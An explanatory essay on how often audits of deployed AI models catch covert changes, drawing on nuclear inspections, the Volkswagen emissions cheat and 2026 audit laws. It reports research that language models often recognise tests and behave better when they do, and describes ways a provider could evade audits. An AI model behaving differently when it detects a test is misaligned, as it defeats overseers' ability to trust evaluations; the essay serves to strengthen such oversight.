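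The next table compares three situations in which the average p is 0.5. In the last column, the test always finds half of all possible changes and never finds the other half.

| Inspections | p is 0.5 | p unknown, any value equally likely | p is either 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% survive | 50% survive | 50% survive |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 19 | 0.0002% | 5% | 50% |
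| 99 | practically none | 1% | 50% |

The mean latency behaves even worse. For a change that starts just after an inspection, the mean number of intervals until detection is the sum of the chances of surviving no inspections, one, two and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum grows without limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The mean latency is therefore infinite, even though the first inspection finds half of all changes. In practice something eventually ends the wait, such as the model being retired. With monthly inspections and a cut-off at ten years, the mean is 5.4 months, compared with 2 months if p is known to be 0.5.

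Each miss is evidence that the test is bad at finding this change. The next inspection has a 1/7 chance of finding it after five misses and a 1/21 chance after 19.

The mean is infinite only because p can be close to zero. If the auditor can rule out values below 0.1, the mean falls to 2.6 intervals. To do so, the auditor can plant known changes and check whether the test finds them, as with the altered copies in TinyChange. If the test finds ten planted changes out of ten, the chance that a similar change goes undetected through five inspections falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 4,400. This result does not extend to changes unlike the planted ones.

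Adding a different inspection method is usually better than repeating the same one. Ten inspections with one method all miss a change with probability 1/11, or 9%. Five inspections with each of two methods reduce that to 1/36, or under 3%, if a change that is hard to find with one method is no more likely to be hard to find with the other.

### Sites that nobody declared

Even a perfect test finds nothing if the inspector applies it to the wrong population. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the inspected areas covered not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha, but after the war inspectors found nuclear activities at 30 sites, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

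Weekly visits to the declared buildings would not have found the other 29 sites. Baker explains that the IAEA's standard agreements were intended to verify material at known facilities and did not require states to report uranium mines and mills. A former inspector writing for SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that also produced large amounts of refined uranium ore. The IAEA did not know about the uranium production, but the United States did, and it bombed the plant on the third night of its air campaign.

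Access alone was not enough to uncover the programme. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights, and their first team arrived in May 1991. Thorne reports that the team found no positive evidence of secret work in the wrecked and stripped buildings. The inspectors did notice that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had a remarkably large electricity supply.

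Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqi workers digging up large discs just after the team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. The next team chased the equipment between military camps and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying it away. On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first team arrived, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had not reported before.

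In response to Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Model Additional Protocol, which its Board of Governors approved on 15 May 1997. States that adopt it must report much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. According to Baker, inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. These samples can contain microscopic particles left by nuclear work. However, the agency depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to decide where to look.

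It is hard to say how well the protocol works. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while the protocol applied to it, which may mean that the protocol deters such attempts or that nobody has noticed one. Inspectors using the protocol's powers found uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. But confirming that a country has nothing hidden is slow. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a standard agreement and an additional protocol.

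An AI auditor could sample the wrong population by testing a copy of the model that users never reach. A developer might give the auditor a model in a test environment while customers use a later version, or the same version with different instructions. An audit of the public API may also miss what the company serves in its own app, to large customers or to its own staff. More frequent audits of one copy improve the evidence about that copy only. The auditor first needs a list of everywhere the company runs its models and a way to check that the list is complete.

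### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met emissions limits only during official tests. *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) describes how engineers found that they could not build an engine that both met new limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to customers, so they wrote software that detected the official laboratory test from its published driving pattern. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

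The first of these cars were from model year 2009, and Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* dates the earliest sales to 2008. In March 2014, West Virginia University published measurements showing far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company on 18 September 2015, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The first public anomaly therefore came between five and six years after sales began, and the accusation came about seven years after.

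The tests in those years were reasonably frequent and sensitive. Manufacturers needed a new certificate for each model year, with results from the published test procedures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's plea agreement with Volkswagen. The accusation covered seven model years. If each round of tests had an independent 50% chance of exposing the software, the chance that all seven would miss it would be less than 1%. But every round used the test that the software could recognise, so the chance of detection, p, was close to zero each time.

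Road measurements showed the difference at once, but not its cause. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed the difference on innocent technical faults. They also sent out a software update, supposedly to reduce emissions, that made the cars better at recognising a test. The settlement required the company to test cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had detected the difference.

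Language models can behave differently during tests without anyone deliberately programming them to. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. Some behave better when they appear to have recognised a test. More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Most of this evidence comes from constructed scenarios, so it is unclear how much test recognition distorts any particular audit.

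The effect on latency depends on whether the model recognises every audit of a given kind or only some of them. Suppose it recognises 80% of audits at random and shows its changed behaviour only in the rest. Then p falls to a fifth, and a mean latency of 3 days becomes 15. If the model recognises every audit of that kind, p is zero and every result is clean. Comparing the answers with a baseline doesn't help, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

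### Checks that raise p itself

Arms inspectors have sometimes solved this kind of problem with a better measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur, and that attempts to read a model's intentions from its internal workings are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute.

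It is easier to check that a model is still the one auditors examined. They can use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code under a modern hash function. The auditor records the hash of the approved weights and computes it again at each inspection. For changes to that file, p is practically 1, even if the change affects only one answer in a million. The mean latency then falls from 14 years to the wait for the next inspection.

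A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but not that the servers are using it. It also doesn't cover the system prompt, the routing of requests or the software that runs the model, unless the auditor hashes those too. Even a harmless conversion to another number format changes the hash. Hashing is decades old and routine for software downloads, but as of 2026 closed-model developers do not routinely let outsiders compute the hash on the machines that serve customers. Without that access, an auditor has to trust the hash the provider reports.

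Attested hardware can link the approved weights file to a particular machine. A processor with this feature hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If that software loads only weights with the approved hash, and the user's encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine, the signature is good evidence that the approved weights are answering that user, but not that they are answering users whose requests go to other machines.

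The user also has to trust the chip maker and the measured software. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from widely used processors using inexpensive equipment and physical access to the server. A data centre's owner always has that access. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors protect their own cameras with tamper-evident seals, and attested servers may need something similar. As of 2026, suitable processors and AI chips are on sale, and cloud companies use them mainly to protect customers' data. Large commercial services do not yet commonly use them to prove to outsiders which weights they run.

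An auditor can check real traffic by picking random requests from the provider's records after users have received the answers. The auditor runs these requests through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether that copy could plausibly have given the recorded answers. The model can't behave differently for the audit, because the requests were ordinary ones when it answered them. Real traffic also includes any secret trigger that someone has used, even one an auditor would never guess, because the trigger has to be sent in a request.

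Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and gives an altered answer to one of them each day. An auditor who rechecks 1% of the traffic has a 1% chance each day of including that request, so the mean latency is 100 days instead of 14 years, provided the comparison detects the altered answer. As in an API audit, the comparison also has to allow for legitimate differences between machines, so some false alarms and misses remain.

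A successful check shows that the approved weights probably produced the sampled answers, which a hash alone cannot show. It doesn't show that the records are complete. If the provider leaves out some requests, the auditor, like the inspectors at Tuwaitha, sees only what was disclosed. Users could keep signed receipts for their answers and compare them with the records. This raises privacy problems, as does showing users' conversations to an auditor. Researchers have built working prototypes of the comparison, but as of 2026 it is not a standard part of outside audits.

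Evaluators with the same access as staff can look for the missing machines and records by reading deployment logs, tracing a request from the user to the server that answered it, and asking engineers why two lists disagree. In Iraq, inspectors learned more from written records than from many of the buildings. Thorne describes how inspectors acting on intelligence searched two offices in Baghdad in September 1991 and found a progress report on weapon design, organisation charts and payrolls. Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors in the car park for days rather than let them leave with the papers.

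The value of such access depends on cooperation, and it doesn't give a single proof as a matching hash does. South Africa gave inspectors access to its former weapons programme in 1993 and granted every request to visit other organisations, according to SIPRI. The inspectors understood the scope of the dismantlement within six months, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use. The IAEA also lost its files on the day-to-day work of the visits in the late 1990s, so later inspectors could not learn from them.

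Staff-level access for outsiders is the least tested of these checks at AI companies. Outside evaluators had examined some models before release, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise to admit embedded evaluators until September 2026. An evaluator who sees the company's systems every day could discover a substitution that no API audit would reveal. But a few people can't watch every server, and they can miss a change that staff hide or don't know about.

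## Writing and judging an audit schedule for a deployed model

Suppose a company uses a language model through a provider's API to sort hospital patients' messages by urgency. It tested the model before signing the contract, and it worries that the provider will secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The company can tolerate about ten days of this and needs three days to switch providers, so its auditor has seven days to detect the change. The company accepts a 5% chance that the auditor misses this deadline.

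### A schedule from start to finish

The smallest change the company wants to catch reroutes 5% of requests to a cheaper model. In trials, the auditor's test flagged 20% of the cheaper model's answers, so d is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. For now, we assume the test never flags an answer from the right model.

At that d, a 95% chance of detection takes 299 checks, so the auditor needs 43 a day to reach it in seven days. If the auditor sends all 43 together once a day, each audit has a 1 − 0.99^43, or 0.35, probability of detecting the change. A change made just after an audit then goes undetected for a mean of 1/0.35, or about 2.85, days.

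Sending one query about every 33 minutes instead lowers the mean to 2.3 days and leaves the 95% point at seven days. Spreading out the queries also helps catch a provider that reroutes requests only when its servers are busy, which an auditor who always checks at three in the morning would never see. The 5% share applies to the auditor's queries only if they resemble the company's own traffic. The auditor should therefore choose query times at random, with more in busy hours, and use prompts like the patients' messages.

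The 20% is the least certain number in this plan. If the test recognised 20 of 100 trial answers from the cheaper model, the true rate could plausibly be 13%. The provider might also choose a substitute more like the original. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the published results implied a recognition rate of about 2%, which would make d 0.001. The table gives the effect on a schedule of 43 checks sent together once a day.

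| Recognition rate | d | Mean, worst start | 95% detected within | Detected within 7 days | Checks a day to meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 | 2.85 days | 7 days | 95% | 43 |
| 13% | 0.0065 | 4.1 days | 11 days | 86% | 66 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 24 days | 70 days | 26% | 428 |

Gao's test costs 0.07 cents a query. At that price, 43 checks a day would cost about $11 a year and 428 would cost about $109. The company can easily afford to plan for the pessimistic case, but more checks also mean more false alarms.

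Suppose the test wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000. At 43 checks a day, this happens about 16 times a year. To reduce false alarms, the auditor can send 1,000 extra queries after each flagged answer and raise the alarm only if the test flags at least five of the new answers. An unchanged model averages one flagged answer per 1,000 queries and reaches five less than 0.4% of the time. If the provider is rerouting 5% of requests, the average is about 11, and the follow-up confirms the change 98% of the time. False alarms fall to about one every 18 years, if errors are independent, and the schedule still meets its target. The follow-ups roughly double the number of queries.

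This works much less well when d is 0.001. Rerouting then raises the rate of flagged answers only from 1 to 1.95 in 1,000, and it takes roughly 27,000 queries to distinguish the two rates reliably. At 428 checks a day, the auditor would need about 150 such follow-ups a year, costing around $3,000 in total. That's still affordable for a hospital supplier, but nearly 30 times the cost of the checks themselves.

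The audit budget has to last as long as the model is deployed. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, and its developer stopped running it after 40 days. It could not have detected any change made after that, however sensitive the questions were.

### What the auditor has to report

If the auditor reports only that seven days of checks found nothing, the company cannot tell whether d was 0.01 or 0.001, so it cannot judge how informative the result is. The auditor should publish enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation.

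| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Change to detect | 5% of requests go to a cheaper model |
| Detectability (d) and how the auditor measured it | 0.01, from a trial in which the test recognised 20 of 100 answers from a named substitute |
| Sample size (n) | 43 queries a day, plus 1,000 after each flagged answer |
| Interval (T) | About 33 minutes on average, at random times |
| False alarm probability (α) | About 0.00015 a day after follow-up, measured on the unchanged model |
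| Dates | First and last check, and every period without checks |
| Baseline | Version of the model, date, and number of answers recorded |
| Excluded changes | Rare triggers, other endpoints, and substitutes that the auditor never tried |

The auditor should also list every alarm, including the ones it dismissed and why it dismissed them. Otherwise a reader can't distinguish a provider that never changed anything from one whose explanations the auditor always accepted. The report should also include queries that the provider refused or failed to answer, because these are missing checks and shouldn't be counted as passed.

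Publishing the inspection dates in advance would help a provider hide a change. The auditor can instead release a cryptographic hash of the schedule at the start, then publish the dates afterwards and use the hash to prove that it did not rearrange them.

When listing excluded changes, an auditor can easily forget that a provider might recognise the audit queries and send only those to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky for the provider, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may be true of a large company, but the auditor should still state whether the provider could have identified its account or its prompts. Short, repeated prompts such as a single "x" are cheap but easy to recognise.

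### Declared updates and the change log

Providers have good reasons to update a model, and customers often want updates. But each declared update makes the old baseline out of date, so the auditor has to record a new one. If the new baseline needs 2,500 answers, collecting them at 43 a day would take 58 days. The auditor should collect them all at once, which would cost less than $2.

The provider could use the update to hide a covert change. If it starts rerouting 5% of requests the day of the update, the rerouted answers become part of the new baseline, and later checks will match it. To prevent this, the auditor can compare the new answers with those of a trusted copy of the new version. Without such a copy, the company can at least repeat the tests it ran before signing the contract. Those tests may show that the service has become worse at sorting urgent messages, but not the cause.

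A change log helps the auditor separate declared updates from covert changes. For each update, the provider records the time, the endpoints affected, a description, and hashes of the new weights and system prompt. The provider sends this entry to the auditor before the update goes live, because if it could add entries later, it could attribute any alarm to a declared update.

When an alarm occurs, the auditor looks for a matching entry in the provider's update log. In the example, detection usually comes within seven days, so an update from the past week might be the cause, or it might be a coincidence. If the provider logs one update a month at random times, there is a 21% chance that an unrelated entry falls in the week before an alarm. With one a week, the chance is 63%, and the auditor could often mistake a covert change for a logged update. Fireworks, the provider with the most frequent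 suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' study, had 2.2 a year per endpoint, which would make the chance 4%. The true rate of updates is probably higher, because the study's strict alarm rule missed small ones.

The auditor should therefore check that the logged update explains the alarm, not just that the dates match. If the entry describes new weights, a trusted copy with those weights should give answers similar to the deployed model's. If the entry describes a shorter system prompt but the answers look like those of a different model, the auditor should ask the provider to explain the mismatch.

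Logged updates that don't set off an alarm are also useful, because the auditor can use them like planted changes to measure how often the test misses. If the provider logs 20 changes to its system prompt and the test detects 15, the auditor can estimate p, the probability of detecting that kind of change on the real service, as 0.75. This estimate may be too high for covert changes, since someone hiding a change would try to make it small.

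Many providers offer version-pinned endpoints, which are each meant to serve one fixed version of a model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators who assess a model once also rely on the API continuing to serve that model. The log for a pinned endpoint should have few or no entries, so an alarm there gives more reason to suspect a covert change than an alarm on an endpoint that always serves the newest version.

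### Annual audits of models that last a few months

Legal rules for AI audits usually leave out most of the numbers in the reporting table. Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

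The audit covers compliance with the Act, including compliance with the safety framework the developer writes for itself. It need not include testing the model customers use. A covert change could still be revealed in the report that developers must publish before or when they release a "substantially modified" model. But each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

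The Act sets no sample size, detection probability or false alarm rate. If each annual audit had a 50% chance of revealing a covert change, a change made just after an audit would go undetected for two years on average. The average would be 18 months for a change made at a random time, and finding 95% of changes would take five audits. The Act requires an audit "annually" without fixing the date, so a developer could arguably hold one audit in January and the next in December of the following year, almost two years apart.

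Short model lifetimes make an annual interval even less suitable. Suppose a provider serves a model for four months and a covert change is present from the first day. A yearly audit on a random date has a one in three chance of falling within those four months. If the audit has a 90% chance of revealing the change, the chance of catching it while the model is in service is only 30%. The next table compares this with more frequent audits.

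| Audits | p for each audit | Caught in service, change present from day one | Caught in service, change starts at a random moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year, on a random date | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Every three months | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Every month | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 43 checks every day, d = 0.01 | 0.35 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |

Monthly audits that miss a change half the time will, on average, detect it sooner than quarterly audits that miss it a tenth of the time. An audit shortly after each release would also miss a tenth of the changes present from the first day, and it would miss every change that began later. An annual audit can still reveal a past change if the developer has kept the model and its records. That might deter a developer, but it would come too late to protect the people who had already used the model.

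The Act would also make a yearly comparison difficult, because a developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid copying or removing materials to protect trade secrets. An auditor who can't keep a baseline has nothing to compare with the next year's model, unless the developer stores the baseline in a form the developer can't alter. But the auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditing profession could therefore make d, n and T part of every audit report without waiting for the legislature.

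The Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. This limits the reporting delay but not the detection latency. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. It does not have to evaluate any model regularly. If it examined a given model in one year out of ten, with a 90% chance of finding a change, the change would go undetected for about 11 years on average. This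 estimate may be too high, because the Commission can respond to warnings instead of choosing models at random. But its request for access must state the reasons and set a deadline, which gives the provider time to restore the original model. Ordinary queries through the public API would not give the provider this notice.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An evaluator who works inside the company every day has almost no interval between inspections. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and have since announced rather different arrangements.

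Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

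Employees may share information with the team except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Excluding customer data is understandable, but it probably prevents the team from rerunning real requests on a trusted copy. That is one of the few checks a model can't recognise as a test, so the team would need another way to confirm what customers receive.

OpenAI chose several smaller projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

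Suppose an embedded team has a 1% chance each day of noticing a covert change that is already in place when it arrives. The team would have a 0.71 probability of finding the change within four months and a 0.34 probability within six weeks. After it leaves, the chance of detection falls to whatever the remaining checks provide. Nobody has measured the 1% figure, and it may be too high for these projects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assignments in training, alignment, monitoring and internal evaluations, but none to check which model answers customers.

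Critics say the access is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

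This criticism matters for how long a change goes undetected, because people who can follow a conversation from one team to another may come across a change they weren't looking for, while people confined to one assignment probably won't. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Apollo has at least secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to see what it could not examine.

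OpenAI presents its programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

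The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes four commitments, under which an outside auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". As quoted, the commitments set no interval between assessments, so a company could arguably keep its promise with only one, and latency would then have no upper limit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord does commit the companies to meet and agree on standards, and they could use those meetings to set an interval and a minimum detection probability.

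### What carries over from arms control

The calculations for broken seals also work for model answers because they depend only on probabilities and intervals. The practice of declaring a stock and then checking it carries over too, with the change log as the declaration. But three differences affect how an auditor should use these methods.

Checks on a model are cheap, so an API auditor, unlike a seal inspector, rarely has to choose between large samples and frequent audits.

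A provider can also change a model and restore it within moments, but the formula T/p assumes that a change lasts until somebody finds it. Suppose the provider reroutes every request for one hour and then stops. An auditor who sends 43 queries in one batch at a random time of day has about a 4% chance of sending them during that hour. If the auditor spreads the same 43 queries over the day, one or two fall within the hour. With a 20% chance of recognising each altered answer, the auditor then has a 33% chance of detecting the change. Spreading the checks therefore helps much more against brief changes than against lasting ones.

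The third difference is that there is no material balance. If someone copies a model's weights, the original is still complete, so an auditor can't add up the known copies and find that one is missing. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that these proofs take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion weights. Even a proof for every answer would not reveal a copy running elsewhere.

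Chips are closer to nuclear material because nobody can duplicate one by copying a file, so Baker bases his more hopeful case on them. He concludes that, with the right preparations, the main problems of verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than those states managed in nuclear arms control. States that feared spying still disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

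Baker's case depends on researchers developing secure chip inspections, which they have yet to do, and on governments setting up a limited verification system early, with powers they can extend quickly. He observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

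He also reports that the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the known attempts are few and the count leaves out any that nobody detected. If there were three attempts and inspectors caught them all, the true detection probability could still be as low as 0.37, which would produce three detections in a row 5% of the time.

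Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, are more doubtful. They draw on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, which lists three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons: private companies rather than governments lead its development, it is digital and can advance in small laboratories without the large physical plants that nuclear weapons need, and it changes so quickly that a treaty may be out of date before negotiators finish it. The Illinois audit duty has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. A developer that replaces its model every four months could go through four models in that time.

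The disagreement is partly about what inspectors would have to establish. Baker wants them to count chips and check them for tampering, which resembles the work of nuclear inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz want to know whether a system will behave dangerously, which physical measurements can't determine. An auditor who only has to show that a deployed model is still the approved one has an easier task, but Baker's method wouldn't be enough for that either, because a provider can run a different model on properly declared chips.

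Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for arms control treaties on AI. They point instead to confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice in which rivals reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreeing to limits. A shared change log would be one such measure. A provider could start one without a treaty, and an auditor could check it against the API from the first day.
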